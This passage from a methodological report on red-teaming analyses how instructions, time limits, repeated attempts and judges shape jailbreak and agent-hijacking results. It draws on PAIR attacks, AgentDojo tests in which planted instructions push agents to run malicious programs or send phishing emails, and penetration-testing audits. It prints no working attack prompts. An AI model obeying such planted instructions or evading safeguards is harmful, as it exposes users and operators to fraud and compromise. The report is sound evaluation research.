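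For each version, the same AI model wrote 100 attacks. It refined them with an established method called PAIR, in which the attacker revises a prompt according to how the target responded. With five target models, this made 22,500 attacks, of which 20,812 produced usable results. A separate model scored each reply from 1 to 10, and the researchers counted 6 or more as a success. The attack success rates for the three levels of detail were:

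| Area of harm | Least specific | Middle | Most specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 19.2% | 18.9% | 15.3% |
| Physical | 14.6% | 13.1% | 12.5% |
| Psychological | 20.7% | 16.0% | 22.7% |
| All three | 18.3% | 16.1% | 17.3% |

Overall, the middle level of specificity had the lowest success rate, but only psychological harm followed that pattern. In the other two areas, more specific instructions led to fewer successes. The fall was much steeper for some individual targets. For physical harm on GLM-5.2, the largest of the five, the success rate dropped from 13.9 per cent with the least specific instructions to about 5 per cent with either of the other two levels. Feffer and colleagues suggest that a well-guarded model refuses requests that name a notorious danger but may answer vaguer ones.

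Other features of the instructions were associated with larger differences. Attacks succeeded 21.7 per cent of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4 per cent when they did not. They succeeded less often when the instructions defined harm (15.1 per cent) than when they did not (18.7 per cent). The researchers suggest that an attacker can imitate an example, whereas a formal definition may make a model more likely to refuse. Medium-length instructions had a lower success rate (14.9 per cent) than short ones (18.0 per cent) or long ones (19.2 per cent). The main patterns held when the researchers used an advanced commercial model as the attacker and when they used it as the target.

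### How much the experiment shows

To compare the influence of instructions with that of the target, the researchers fitted a statistical model of this form:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = instruction properties + area of harm + template + target

Here p is the probability that an attack succeeds, and p / (1 − p) is the odds of success. The template is the original set of instructions. Each area, template and target shifts the left-hand side up or down by its own amount. The standard deviation of these shifts, a measure of their typical size, was 0.214 for areas of harm and 0.273 for targets. An upward shift of one standard deviation multiplies the odds of success by e^0.214 = 1.24 for areas and e^0.273 = 1.31 for targets.

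These figures are typical amounts of variation, not differences between any two particular areas or models. Suppose attacks succeed 17 per cent of the time on average. The rate would rise to about 20 per cent for an area of harm one standard deviation easier than average, and to about 21 per cent for a target one standard deviation weaker. Feffer and colleagues conclude that what an exercise focuses on matters nearly as much as which model it tests.

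That conclusion depends on which models the researchers tested. Three of the five targets were Mistral models, and the other two were GLM models. Attacks on the advanced commercial model succeeded less often, so testing several well-defended products would probably have shown bigger differences between targets. Three areas of harm and five targets are also too few to estimate typical variation precisely, no matter how many attacks they ran on each.

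By the researchers' measure, the instruction properties explained only 6.2 per cent of the variation between attacks, and adding the area of harm, template and target raised the total to 10.1 per cent. Low figures are normal when each result is either a success or a failure, and a small effect can add up over many attacks. If the association with examples is causal, adding examples to the instructions would produce about 73 more successes in every 1,000 attacks. But the researchers' statement that instructions "strongly" shape results goes further than these figures justify. In a short exercise, luck and the choice of individual prompts could easily hide the effect.

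The effects of examples and definitions are less certain because the researchers did not vary them independently. Only the templates from Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute contained examples, and only those from Meta and the institute defined harm. Each comparison is therefore between two templates and the other three, and the templates also differ in tone, length and purpose. Even thousands of attacks cannot separate these influences when they all come from the same five templates. For example, long instructions had a slightly higher success rate than short ones, but the order reversed once the statistical model adjusted for the other factors. Feffer and colleagues acknowledge the problem and accept that definitions might even help if the instructions were otherwise identical.

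The researchers varied the level of detail deliberately, so that evidence is stronger, but the more specific versions also named different harms. In the autonomy series, the least specific version was about people losing control over their decisions and identity, the middle one was about copyright, and the most specific gave the example of reproducing a long passage from a novel. The lower success rate for the most specific version may reflect how well the models refused to copy novels, rather than a general effect of precise instructions.

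A larger problem for anyone planning an exercise is that success rate does not measure how many different weaknesses testers find. Suppose one set of instructions leads to 20 successes in 100 attacks, all exploiting the same weakness, and another leads to ten successes in 100 attacks, each exposing a different weakness. The first has twice the success rate but finds a tenth as many weaknesses. The experiment did not count distinct weaknesses, and it pooled harms of different severity. Feffer and colleagues recommend rewriting instructions as a nearly free way to draw out more harm. An organiser who followed this advice by adding examples might get more successes but a narrower search, if testers mostly copied the examples.

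There is a hint of this in the data from human testers. Anthropic's instructions offered four example topics, including asking for help with something illegal, such as robbing a bank. In the comparison by Weidinger and colleagues, the two groups about crime and malicious requests contain 36 per cent of Anthropic's conversations. Crowdworkers may well have thought of crime anyway, and no one gave a similar crowd the same instructions without the example. The *PBT-Bench* experiment, in which varying one model's instructions exposed additional bugs, is better evidence about coverage. Both that experiment and the 2026 study used AI testers, so neither shows how strongly people respond to changes in wording.

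### Assigning testers to specific risks

If testers with open instructions drift towards the same topics, organisers can assign them areas to test, as in STAR. For each conversation, a computer randomly filled in a template that specified which content rule the tester should make the model break, how aggressively to behave and what kind of use to imitate, such as searching for information. If the rule concerned hate speech or stereotypes, the assignment also named a demographic group to target. The tester chose the topic. In January 2024, the 225 testers produced 8,360 conversations, averaging about 16 turns each.

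The assignments steered testers. The most common themes were gender stereotypes, racism and medical topics, which the organisers had asked for. Attacks were spread fairly evenly across demographic groups, except for a few from which the organisers could not recruit enough people. By contrast, Weidinger and colleagues note that the open-ended instructions at Anthropic and DEF CON led testers to concentrate on areas the organisers had not described as their main targets.

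STAR does not seem to have broadened the search, however. Its three largest groups contain 56 per cent of its conversations, compared with 52 per cent for Anthropic's three largest and 43 per cent for DEF CON's (calculated from the published counts). Weidinger and colleagues claim only that structured instructions gave greater control without more clustering, and these figures roughly support that. The comparison used existing collections of conversations with different models, so it cannot isolate the effect of the instructions.

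Random assignment also lets organisers know how often testers tried each kind of attack. If an open-ended exercise finds no stereotypes about a particular group, perhaps nobody looked for them. In STAR, the organisers could compare the model's behaviour across groups because they had assigned attacks on each one. They found no significant differences by race or gender alone, but the model was more likely to produce hateful or stereotyped output about some combinations of the two, including some groups of non-White women. Testers choosing their own topics would probably not have made enough attempts on each combination to reveal this.

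The organisers also matched judges to the group a conversation targeted. Members of the group decided that the model had broken the hate-speech rule in 50 per cent of cases, compared with 41 per cent for outsiders. For stereotypes, the difference was too small to rule out chance. Testers who belonged to the group were not significantly better at making the model misbehave. In this exercise, personal experience seems to have helped people recognise harmful replies more than it helped them obtain them.

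Assigned risks still come from someone's list. STAR took its rules from a company policy and tested only in English, which helps explain why it missed the advice and software problems users had flagged. Testers can also handle only a limited number of requirements at once, and Weidinger and colleagues warn that detailed assignments may make it harder for specialists to use their expertise. They suggest giving specialists the assignments as starting points. An organiser could also add users' complaints to the list and reserve some time for free exploration, so that testers check the known risks and still have a chance to find others.

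### Publishing the scope and the instructions

Even a well-designed exercise leaves things out, and readers need to know what. Feffer and colleagues argue that an attack success rate is uninterpretable without the instructions that produced it, and that organisers should at least describe those instructions along the 13 dimensions. Their experiment gives only moderate support for such a strong claim, since most of the variation had causes other than the instructions. Exclusions support it better, because a 30-word limit on messages or a ban on testing connected software can remove a whole class of failures, and readers could not infer either rule from the results.

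Some research teams publish their full prompts, others withhold them to prevent misuse, and some mention red-teaming without describing the instructions. Written instructions may also be incomplete, because organisers at a live event can answer questions and give hints that are not in the final report.

Publishing a prompt that reliably produces attacks risks misuse, but that risk seldom justifies hiding the scope. The bank could say that two testers spent three days typing English into a chat window, looking for leaks of customer data and dangerous financial advice. It could add that they did not test the account-lookup software and had no access to the model's internals, and it could include the wording of their instructions. Customers could then see that nobody had tested the assistant in Spanish, while attackers would learn very little.

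## What a time limit leaves unfound

Testers may run out of time before they reach a failure the rules allow them to look for. In the discovery model, a longer time limit raises the chance of finding each failure. In practice, a deadline also changes how people work, because a tester with three days will skip approaches that a tester with three months would try.

### Taking the easiest way in

*Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, describes this effect in weapons testing. GAO's auditors read security assessments of selected weapons tested between 2012 and 2017 and interviewed officials from all the military test organisations and nine weapons programmes. Pentagon officials told them most assessments lasted from a few days to a few weeks. Outside events cut one test short, leaving the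 team only 41 hours with the system. Real attackers can take far longer. Those behind the 2014 breach of the US government's personnel office were in its networks for at least 14 months.

Because they had little time, test teams looked for the easiest or most effective way to gain access. This makes sense if the task is to show that an attacker could take control, since a second route adds little to the demonstration. But the system's owner then learns about only one way in. Some teams gained administrator access to software by looking up its default password on the internet, which gave them little reason to try anything harder.

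Testers can also spend their limited time on known vulnerabilities. One programme had fixed only one of the 20 vulnerabilities found in an earlier assessment, and the next team took control of the system through those that remained. Another team exploited ten vulnerabilities that earlier testers had reported. A short test of an unrepaired system may therefore do little more than confirm the previous report. An organiser with a small budget would learn more by fixing the known vulnerabilities first, or by telling testers to ignore them.

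Some programme officials dismissed their test results as unrealistic because the testers had more information and access than an attacker would. Test organisations and the National Security Agency replied that the extra help compensates for limits on time and money that attackers do not face. This is a good answer if the aim is to find failures, since a design document can save weeks of exploration. It works less well if the aim is to learn how long a real attack would take, because the help may remove the hardest step. The bank could compensate for its testers' limits in the same way, by giving them the assistant's hidden instructions and a list of the software the assistant can operate.

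GAO cites DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office, for the general observation that longer tests find more, but the audit gives no figures for how much more.

### Five-day exercises and year-round operations

DOT&E wrote in *Cybersecurity*, its chapter on fiscal 2017, that a five-day exercise is "barely long enough" to confirm that troops are ready for their ordinary missions, even without a realistic cyber attack. Most tests and training events lasted one to two weeks. Red teams that had longer to plan and carry out their attacks often found more vulnerabilities and better understood what these meant for military operations.

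Teams also need time between tests. DOT&E's chapter on fiscal 2018, also titled *Cybersecurity*, describes an Army red team that carried out more than 200 events that year, about four a week. The team met its objectives in most of them, but DOT&E saw a growing number of cases in which it needed more time. Networks had become harder to penetrate, and the team had too little time to prepare the range of attacks the imitated adversary would use. Red teams in general lacked the time and money to develop new tools. A team on such a schedule will probably reuse the attacks it already has, so running more tests can narrow the range of attacks tried in each one.

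The Army team's experience also suggests that a fixed time limit becomes less adequate as the target improves. If the same five-day test produces fewer findings each year, the system may have fewer failures, or the remaining ones may take more than five days to find.

DOT&E's remedy was "persistent cyber operations", in which red teams have standing permission to work on a network for long periods outside the exercises. This gives them time to explore slowly enough to avoid notice, then move from one system to the next. DOT&E reported that in fiscal 2017 such operations showed a way to find vulnerabilities that would otherwise have gone undetected. In fiscal 2021, it paid for them at six military commands, but there were so few planners and operators that DOT&E called the work more "part-time" than persistent. By fiscal 2023, DOT&E had combined the teams that worked on a network before an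 exercise with those that attacked during it, so a short exercise could start from access that had taken much longer to obtain.

None of this is a controlled comparison. DOT&E published no counts of findings by length of test, the teams with more time may also have been more skilled, and the office was arguing for more red-team funding. Its explanation is still plausible, because an attacker who has to avoid detection cannot rush the same work into a week.

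### Reading a discovery curve

A discovery curve plots the number of findings against time spent, which shows whether testers were still finding failures when they stopped. Such curves are hard to produce for human testers because reports seldom record when each discovery happened. Meyers, Almassari and colleagues (2022), in *Examining Penetration Tester Behavior in the Collegiate Penetration Testing Competition*, reconstructed one from a 2019 student contest. Ten teams, all winners of regional rounds, each attacked their own copy of a fictional bank's network. They had three hours on Friday evening and ten on Saturday.

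The teams made 98 discoveries of 37 different vulnerabilities. Even with more than four billion log entries, the researchers could fully reconstruct only 45 of the discoveries:

| Working time | Timed discoveries | Discoveries per hour, all teams |
|---|---|---|
| First 3 hours | 21 | 7.0 |
| Next 3 hours | 22 | 7.3 |
| Last 7 hours | 2 | 0.3 |

The curve is almost flat after six hours, but even the best team missed at least 19 of the 37 vulnerabilities. Individual teams reported between 4 and 18. By a count from the published results, 16 of the vulnerabilities were each found by only one team.

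The curve also shows new findings continuing at a steady pace and then almost stopping, whereas constant discovery rates would have made them gradually rarer. Jonsson and Olovsson (1997), in *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior*, offer a possible explanation based on earlier intrusion experiments. They suggest that attackers begin with a learning phase, in which they rarely succeed. In the standard phase that follows, they apply known methods and succeed much more often. When those methods run out, they enter an innovative phase, in which they have to invent new ones and again rarely succeed. In the standard phase, the times between successful breaches followed an exponential distribution, as they would if breaches occurred randomly at a constant average rate.

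The students' first six hours look like a standard phase, and their last seven could be the beginning of an innovative one. But Meyers and colleagues also found that teams moved from exploring the network to preparing attacks, and the teams also had to document their findings. The curve would flatten whether they had looked everywhere or had just stopped looking.

A simple calculation helps to interpret a curve. Divide the working time into two equal halves, and let n₁ and n₂ be the numbers of new findings in each. If all N failures are equally hard to find and a share q of them survives each half, then on average n₁ = N(1 − q) and n₂ = Nq(1 − q). The number still unfound is Nq², which works out as

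failures left = n₂² / (n₁ − n₂)

With eight findings in the first half and four in the second, the estimate would be 16/4 = 4 remaining failures. If the second half produces as many findings as the first, the formula has no finite answer, because the rate of discovery has not slowed.

The formula's estimate can be far too low when some failures are harder to find than others. In the earlier example of a target with 20 failures, a single tester would average 2.27 findings in the first half of the time box and 1.33 in the second. From these figures, the formula estimates that 1.9 failures remain, but the true average is 11.4 within the scope, plus the five that the rules exclude. The curve bends because the tester is running out of obvious failures, and the obscure ones barely affect its shape. If the rate of finding each failure stays constant, differences in difficulty can only raise the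 true average above the formula's figure, so an organiser should treat that figure as a minimum.

A curve that is still rising steeply at the deadline is strong evidence that the test ended too soon, but a flat curve shows only that these testers, using these methods, had slowed down. The Grok agent in the Windows study slowed down while many bugs remained in its targets. One practical check is to bring in a new tester for the last day. If that person quickly finds several new failures, the original team had run out of ideas while there were still failures to find.

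### Hours and attempts in AI exercises

Discovery curves are easier to draw for AI exercises, because the organisers can record the time of every prompt. But the lengths of the exercises are harder to compare, because some organisers limit hours and others limit queries. A person might need days to send the 800 prompts that Nasr and colleagues allowed their automated attacker, but a program might send them in minutes.

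Developers also limit how many tokens (words or parts of words) a model may generate. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the testing practices of eight developers. It records flexible token limits in tests of hacking ability, and results based on five attempts in some tests of knowledge about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. These tests measure what a model can do rather than search for ways round its safeguards. In both kinds of testing, a model that runs out of tokens halfway through an attack may appear unable to complete it.

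Public competitions show how much effort a large crowd can put in. Gray Swan (2025), the company that ran the agent competition with 1.8 million attempts, reports that the competition lasted about a month and covered 44 harmful behaviours, which the organisers introduced in four waves. Each of the 22 models received about 82,000 attempts on average. A single tester sending one prompt a minute would need 34 working weeks to make that many attempts on one model.

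The crowd needed far less time to make the agents misbehave. About 62,000 attempts succeeded, or one in 29. An article on Towards AI reports that nearly all the agents misbehaved within 10 to 100 attempts, though its author had some doubts about the study's method. Dziemian (2026) reports that none of the 13 models in the later competition was immune, with an average of about 21,000 attempts per model. An afternoon may therefore be enough to show that an agent can fail, but it is far too short to find most of the ways it can fail.

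### What repeated attempts reveal

Testers can spend extra time repeating an attack or inventing a new one. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined both in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025. It used AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces in which an AI agent does an ordinary task and comes across planted instructions to do something harmful. The agent ran on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet released in October 2024, so the success rates are out of date, but how they changed is still informative.

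For five harmful tasks, such as running a malicious program or sending phishing emails, an average of 57 per cent of attacks succeeded when the researchers tried each once, and 80 per cent succeeded within 25 attempts. If every attack had an independent 57 per cent chance on each try, practically all would have succeeded within 25. The attacks must therefore have differed in how likely they were to work, as the harmful requests studied by Schaeffer and colleagues did.

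These two figures do not show whether the success rate had levelled off. Suppose that about 56 per cent of the attacks always work and the others work on about 3 per cent of tries. Alternatively, suppose that 80 per cent of the attacks work on 71 per cent of tries and the others never work. Both possibilities match CAISI's averages, but they lead to very different forecasts:

| Attempts | If the rest seldom work | If the rest never work |
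|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | 57% |
| 5 | 62% | 80% |
| 25 | 80% | 80% |
| 100 | 98% | 80% |

In the first case, an attacker who tries 100 times will almost always succeed. In the second, a fifth of the attacks will fail however often anyone repeats them. The success rate after five attempts would have distinguished the two cases, so organisers should publish the rate at several earlier points as well as at the end.

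New attacks made a larger difference in CAISI's other experiment, although the two experiments used different tasks, so their gains are not directly comparable. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11 per cent of the time. Working with red-teamers from the UK AI Security Institute, the researchers developed attacks specifically for this model, using some of the ordinary tasks in one simulated workplace. The best new attack succeeded 81 per cent of the time on tasks they had held back, and the new attacks also worked in the other three workplaces. A team that had spent all its allotted time rerunning known attacks would have thought this agent much safer than it was.

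The number of repeats in a test should reflect how many attempts an attacker could make. CAISI notes that repetition helps most when each attempt takes few resources. Someone attacking the bank's assistant can send thousands of messages unless the bank limits them, whereas someone who plants instructions in a document may have to wait for the agent to read it. If the bank blocks an account after ten suspicious messages, a test with 25 attempts from one account would overstate the danger, and a test with one attempt would understate it.

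### Minimum lengths in EU rules

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) prevents very short tests by setting a minimum length for threat-led penetration tests, in which testers imitate the attackers most likely to target a particular financial firm. The rules cover large banks, stock exchanges, insurers and other firms that the authorities consider important enough. Testers attack the firm's live systems without most of its staff knowing. Before they start, a separate provider typically spends about four weeks gathering intelligence on the firm and its likely attackers.

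The attack phase must last at least 12 weeks. An external team needs a manager with at least five years' experience of penetration testing and red-teaming, and at least two more testers with two years each. Together, they must have taken part in at least five previous assignments. In exceptional circumstances, a firm may hire people who fall short of these requirements if it takes and records measures to reduce the resulting risks.

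Over 12 weeks at 40 hours a week, each tester would have 480 hours, 20 times as many as in a three-day exercise. Under the discovery model, a tester with a 10 per cent chance of finding an obscure failure in three days would have an 88 per cent chance of finding it in 12 weeks. This assumes that the tester spends all that time searching at a constant rate, which the student contest gives reason to doubt.

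The rules also give testers a different aim, which is to reach agreed objectives, called flags, in the systems that support the firm's most important activities. They may spend weeks following one route towards a flag and report few separate failures. The Commission contrasts this with a conventional penetration test, which examines the weaknesses of a single system in detail. A 12-week test can therefore imitate an attack realistically and still have low coverage.

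Even 12 weeks may be too short for the testers to reach every flag. If they get stuck and have no reasonable alternative, for example because time is short, the firm may give them a "leg-up", such as access to an internal network. They can then test the later stages of the attack instead of spending the remaining weeks at the first obstacle. The final report needs to disclose this help, because the results that follow it show what an attacker could do after getting in, not whether one would get in unaided.

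The minimum could also become a formality, because it counts calendar weeks and testers might work full-time or only occasionally during them. The European Commission (2025) reduces this risk by requiring the test's length to be proportionate to its scope and complexity, and by requiring the firm, the testers and the authority's test managers to agree on when the attack phase ends. The experience requirement should exclude beginners, but years of work did not predict results well among the human testers described earlier.

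The safety chapter of the EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) covers general-purpose AI models that pose systemic risks, and calls for signatories to consider the computing resources available when a model is in use. According to the Future of Life Institute, signatories must also test their models with methods that match the abilities of likely attackers. They can, for example, adjust rate limits and the computing power a model may use for each answer, give it tools, or retrain it. These measures can make each hour of testing more productive, but testers still need enough hours to think of new attacks.

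A 12-week minimum would also be awkward for many AI products. If the developer changes the model or its instructions in week six, the early findings may describe a version that customers no longer use. A minimum number of working hours on each major version would suit such products better, provided the organisers record how the testers spent those hours.

### More hours, more testers or continuous testing

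In the discovery model, doubling one tester's time has the same effect as adding an identical tester. The student contest offers a rough comparison with real people. The published table of which team found what makes it possible to calculate how many vulnerabilities a randomly chosen group of teams would have found between them:

| Teams | Average vulnerabilities found (of 37) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9.8 |
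| 2 | 15.5 |
| 3 | 20.0 |
| 5 | 26.8 |
| 10 | 37.0 |

A second team would have added 5.7 vulnerabilities on average. If the discoveries without recorded times followed the same pattern as the timed ones, each team averaged less than half a discovery in the last seven hours, and a second team would be a much better choice than those extra hours. But if they all came late, each team averaged about 5.5 discoveries in those seven hours, nearly as many as a second team would have added in 13 hours. The comparison can't be settled without the missing times, although the sharp fall in timed discoveries favours adding teams.

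The model leaves out the time each extra tester needs to learn the system before finding much. Suppose that takes a day. Two teams with three days each have four productive days in total, while one team with six days has five. One of the two teams could save time by reading the other's notes, but it might then repeat the other's assumptions. A system that is hard to learn is therefore another reason to give testers more time instead of adding testers, besides the chance to follow a chain of exploits further.

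Continuous testing spreads the effort over the year, which also helps with failures that appear after the test. DOT&E's version is a cycle in which testers find a vulnerability, the owner fixes it and the testers check the repair. In fiscal 2018, one command took no more than 60 days to fix every vulnerability an assessment had identified, and the testers confirmed the repairs. Fixing known failures this way keeps the next team from spending its time exploiting them again.

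There are usually too few human testers to test all year, as the "part-time" operations of 2021 showed. DOT&E had already recommended automated attacks in fiscal 2018, partly because red teams were in short supply. The bank could have software rerun known attacks after every update and reserve its human testers' few days for substantial changes, such as letting the assistant transfer money as well as look up balances.

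## Whether a repeated exercise finds the same failures

Repeating an exercise can mean resending the same attempt, having another judge assess the same output, or having another team search the same target. The first two show whether a known finding is repeatable. Reproducibility between whole exercises also depends on whether another team would find the same failures, so measuring it requires a second search. For example, if the bank's software reruns known attacks after every update, the bank will learn whether an old failure is still there, but not whether different testers would have found it.

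All of a report's findings can recur when someone reruns its prompts, yet another team searching independently may miss some of them. The bank's first pair of testers had four findings. Suppose all four prompts work every time, and every judge agrees the results are failures. The second pair still found only two of the four, because they never thought of the other prompts. The bank could truthfully call all four findings repeatable, but a customer might wrongly conclude that any competent team would have written the same report.

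### Sending the same attempt again

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so a prompt might make the bank's assistant leak a balance on only 5 per cent of tries. The chance that none of ten tries produces the leak is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. If two teams each send the same prompt ten times to the same target and use the same judge, there is a 16 per cent chance that both see the leak, a 36 per cent chance that neither does, and a 48 per cent chance that only one does and their reports disagree.

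A tester who only wants to see the leak once needs 59 tries for a 95 per cent chance. Stating how often it happens takes many more. For a success rate p and a margin of error m, the number of independent tries needed for 95 per cent confidence is roughly

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

Measuring a 5 per cent rate to within two percentage points takes about 460 tries, and to within one point about 1,800. A reported rate of 5 per cent after 20 tries is based on a single success, which is compatible with a true rate from about 0.1 to 25 per cent.

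*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measured this variation in four small open models. Each model received 876 harmful requests 20 times, at four temperatures (the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are). A judge sorted the replies into refusals, partial compliance and full compliance. Depending on the model, between 18 and 28 per cent of the requests got more than one verdict. Even at zero temperature, where a model should always choose the most likely word, 5 to 12 per cent of the requests got more than one verdict over five runs. Larsen attributes this partly to the hardware's arithmetic and partly to inconsistency in the judge.

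For one of the models, a single reply matched the verdict from repeated sampling 92.5 per cent of the time. Larsen recommends ten replies per request when the temperature varies. That is enough to learn what a model usually does, but a request that the model refuses 17 times out of 20 is still a problem if attackers can keep trying.

A network of government AI institutes found more variation in tests of hacking skill. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, report that two models attempted each of 79 tasks ten times. One model solved 57 per cent of the tasks on some tries but not others, and the other did so on 49 per cent. Uncertainty about the overall success rate fell over the first five tries and then levelled off. Five is far fewer than 460, but five tries at each of 79 tasks make 395 in all. Estimating an average over many tasks takes few repeats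 of each, but estimating the rate of one particular failure takes many repeats of the same test.

The target may also change between tries. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study of model judges, left out commercial models partly because their developers often update or withdraw them without notice. Suppose an attack on such a model works on six of 20 tries in January and two of 20 in March. The developer may have fixed something, but if the true rate was 20 per cent in both months, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six.

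Organisers can build these checks into the rules. According to CSET (2024), participants at the 2024 DEF CON event had to show that an input was statistically likely to produce bad output, and human judges then reviewed every report. These rules exclude flukes, but they may also exclude rare failures that a persistent attacker could trigger.

### Asking another judge

People can agree fairly well on whether an output is harmful. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025) measured agreement between human raters with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Alpha was 0.80 overall, but ranged from 0.82 for GPT-4o's outputs to 0.53 for Claude Sonnet 3.5's. Alpha also tends to fall when nearly all outputs deserve the same rating, so the raters did not necessarily disagree more often about Claude. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports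 that changing a prompt's wording can shift people's harm ratings by 100 points, even when the dangerous content stays the same.

Raw agreement can make judges look more reliable than they are. In Larsen's study, two model judges gave the same verdict on 89.1 per cent of replies, but their score on Cohen's kappa, another measure that allows for chance, was only 0.62:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

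Because most replies were refusals, two judges that assigned verdicts at random in these proportions would still have agreed about 71 per cent of the time.

Model judges disagree with people more when the target is an agent. The institutes' exercise included a second set of tests, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, in nine languages. Depending on the language, one model judge disagreed with the human annotators on 15 to 36 per cent of tasks and another on 23 to 41 per cent. The judges were usually more lenient than the annotators. For example, some agents started on a malicious task and then paused to ask a question. The annotators counted this as a failure because the agent had partly complied, while some model judges passed it because the agent had not finished.

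The human annotators also disagreed with one another about some records, for instance over whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without anonymising it. Different institutes annotated different languages, so strict annotators could have made a model look less safe in their language than it was.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* found errors in the other direction. The researchers attacked four open models and used an automatic judge to pick out the replies that seemed harmful. People then rated 6,642 of these from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), with 3 or more counting as harmful. By the paper's counts, only 1,437 of them, or 22 per cent, were rated harmful. (The paper swaps the two percentages, but also notes that low scores were the most common.) On a balanced subset of 2,746 replies, four other model judges did only slightly better than chance on average.

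That result is less serious than it sounds, because the researchers had left out every reply that the first judge considered safe, including the many plain refusals that any judge would get right. Only the hard cases remained. But errors on hard cases still matter a great deal for attacks that produce many replies and keep the one that looks worst. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000, it has a 63 per cent chance of flagging at least one in a batch of 1,000. One attack in the study, Best-of-N, made up to 10,000 attempts per request.

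Judges who agree on every score can still rank two models differently if they use different cutoffs for what counts as a failure. Suppose two models each give 100 replies, and a judge scores them on the same five-point scale. Model A has 30 replies that score 3 or higher, five of which score above 3. Model B has 20 that score 3 or higher, 15 of which score above 3.

| What counts as a success | Model A | Model B |
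|---|---|---|
| A score of 3 or more | 30% | 20% |
| A score of 4 or more | 5% | 15% |

*What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) ran eight evaluators on the same outputs and found that the choice of evaluator and cutoff could change the success rate and, in one comparison, which model appeared more robust. It also reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that many took their criteria from earlier datasets or judges without stating them.

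Changing how success is scored can reverse which of two models appears more vulnerable to an attack. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, cite an experiment in which one attack succeeded 24 per cent of the time against Claude Haiku and 40 per cent against Claude 3.5 Sonnet when a set of fixed rules scored the results. When ChatGPT scored them, the rates were 64 and 36 per cent.

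### When success rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft argue that comparisons of attack success rates often do not support the conclusions researchers draw from them. They treat a success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, much as the survival rate in a medical trial estimates how patients in general would fare. They show that researchers make comparisons in red-teaming studies that are as unsound as comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one.

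In one published study, a method called Generation Exploitation had a success rate of 89 per cent and an older method, GCG, had 31 per cent. The first figure came from sampling 392 replies to each request, eight at each of 49 settings, and using a scoring model to pick the most harmful-looking one. The second came from a single reply to each request. A request that works 1 per cent of the time has a 98 per cent chance (1 − 0.99³⁹²) of working at least once in 392 independent tries. The two figures measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show which method is better.

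Chouldechova and colleagues then tested how often repetition alone would succeed. They sent 160 unaltered requests to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each, at a very high temperature, and 83 per cent of the requests succeeded at least once. The best of 17 elaborate attacks in an earlier study had scored 88 per cent on the same model. The two studies used different judges, so the comparison is approximate, but much of that attack's apparent advantage may have come from repeated tries.

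They set two conditions that are together enough for a meaningful comparison. The first, "conceptual coherence", is that the underlying probabilities are worth comparing. Both exercises need compatible definitions of success, similar kinds of harmful request, and comparable access and resources for the attacker. They also need to combine attempts in the same way, for example by both counting the first try or both counting the best of 50.

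The second, "measurement validity", is that each success rate accurately estimates its probability. This fails if the requests are not harmful. One study counted asking for tips on using adult dating apps as a forbidden request. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of that study's ten requests about political activities.

Validity also fails if the judge makes different errors on different targets. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of real non-successes that it wrongly counts as successes. For single attempts, the expected result is

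reported rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

In their example, two systems both have a true rate of 50 per cent and the judge is 80 per cent accurate on each, but the reported rates are 46 and 60 per cent. This happens if the judge has a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 on the first system, and 0.90 and 0.30 on the second. Equal overall accuracy is therefore not enough to make the reported rates comparable.

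With these error rates, the judge produces a 14-point gap between the systems whenever their true rates are equal, so a reported gap of 50 points would still reflect a real difference. The argument is a stronger objection to close rankings than to large gaps. As Chouldechova and colleagues acknowledge, it also matters little when an exercise aims only to show that a failure exists, because one genuine example is enough.

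### Exercises in which several teams tested one system

A true replication would give two teams the same unchanged target, rules and time, keep them apart, have one judge assess both sets of results, and compare their findings. No published AI red-team exercise appears to have done all of this with human teams, though several have done part of it.

In late 2024, the US, UK and Singapore institutes ran the same three-part test plan on one model, Llama 3.1 405B, although only the US institute ran the multilingual part. On a set of school maths problems, Singapore's initial score was 89.9 per cent, compared with 96.4 for the US and 94.8 for the UK. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, the teams shared their code and logs and traced the gap to limits on output length and how their software extracted answers. Singapore's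 corrected score was 96.2. On a reading test, the US score was almost ten points above the UK's, mainly because the US team put more work into its prompts.

Three expert teams got different scores for the same model on ability tests with fixed questions and known answers. Teams that also have to invent questions to find failures would presumably differ more.

The network's second exercise tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages, and its third was the agent exercise described by Seah and colleagues. In the third, participants from nine countries and institutions divided the work instead of duplicating it. Singapore ran the main tests on fraud and leaks, once for each combination of model and language. In the hacking tests, the institutes started from a common set-up and then varied different settings. The exercise improved the network's methods, as its organisers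 intended, but could not show whether two institutes would have found the same failures.

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's models. OpenAI (2025) warns that its results are not exact, "apples-to-apples" comparisons. In one set of tests, OpenAI replayed conversations that human red-teamers had developed against particular OpenAI models. The Claude models did well, but these conversations may have missed weaknesses specific to Claude. Replaying conversations shows whether known failures carry over to another model, but a new red team might find different failures.

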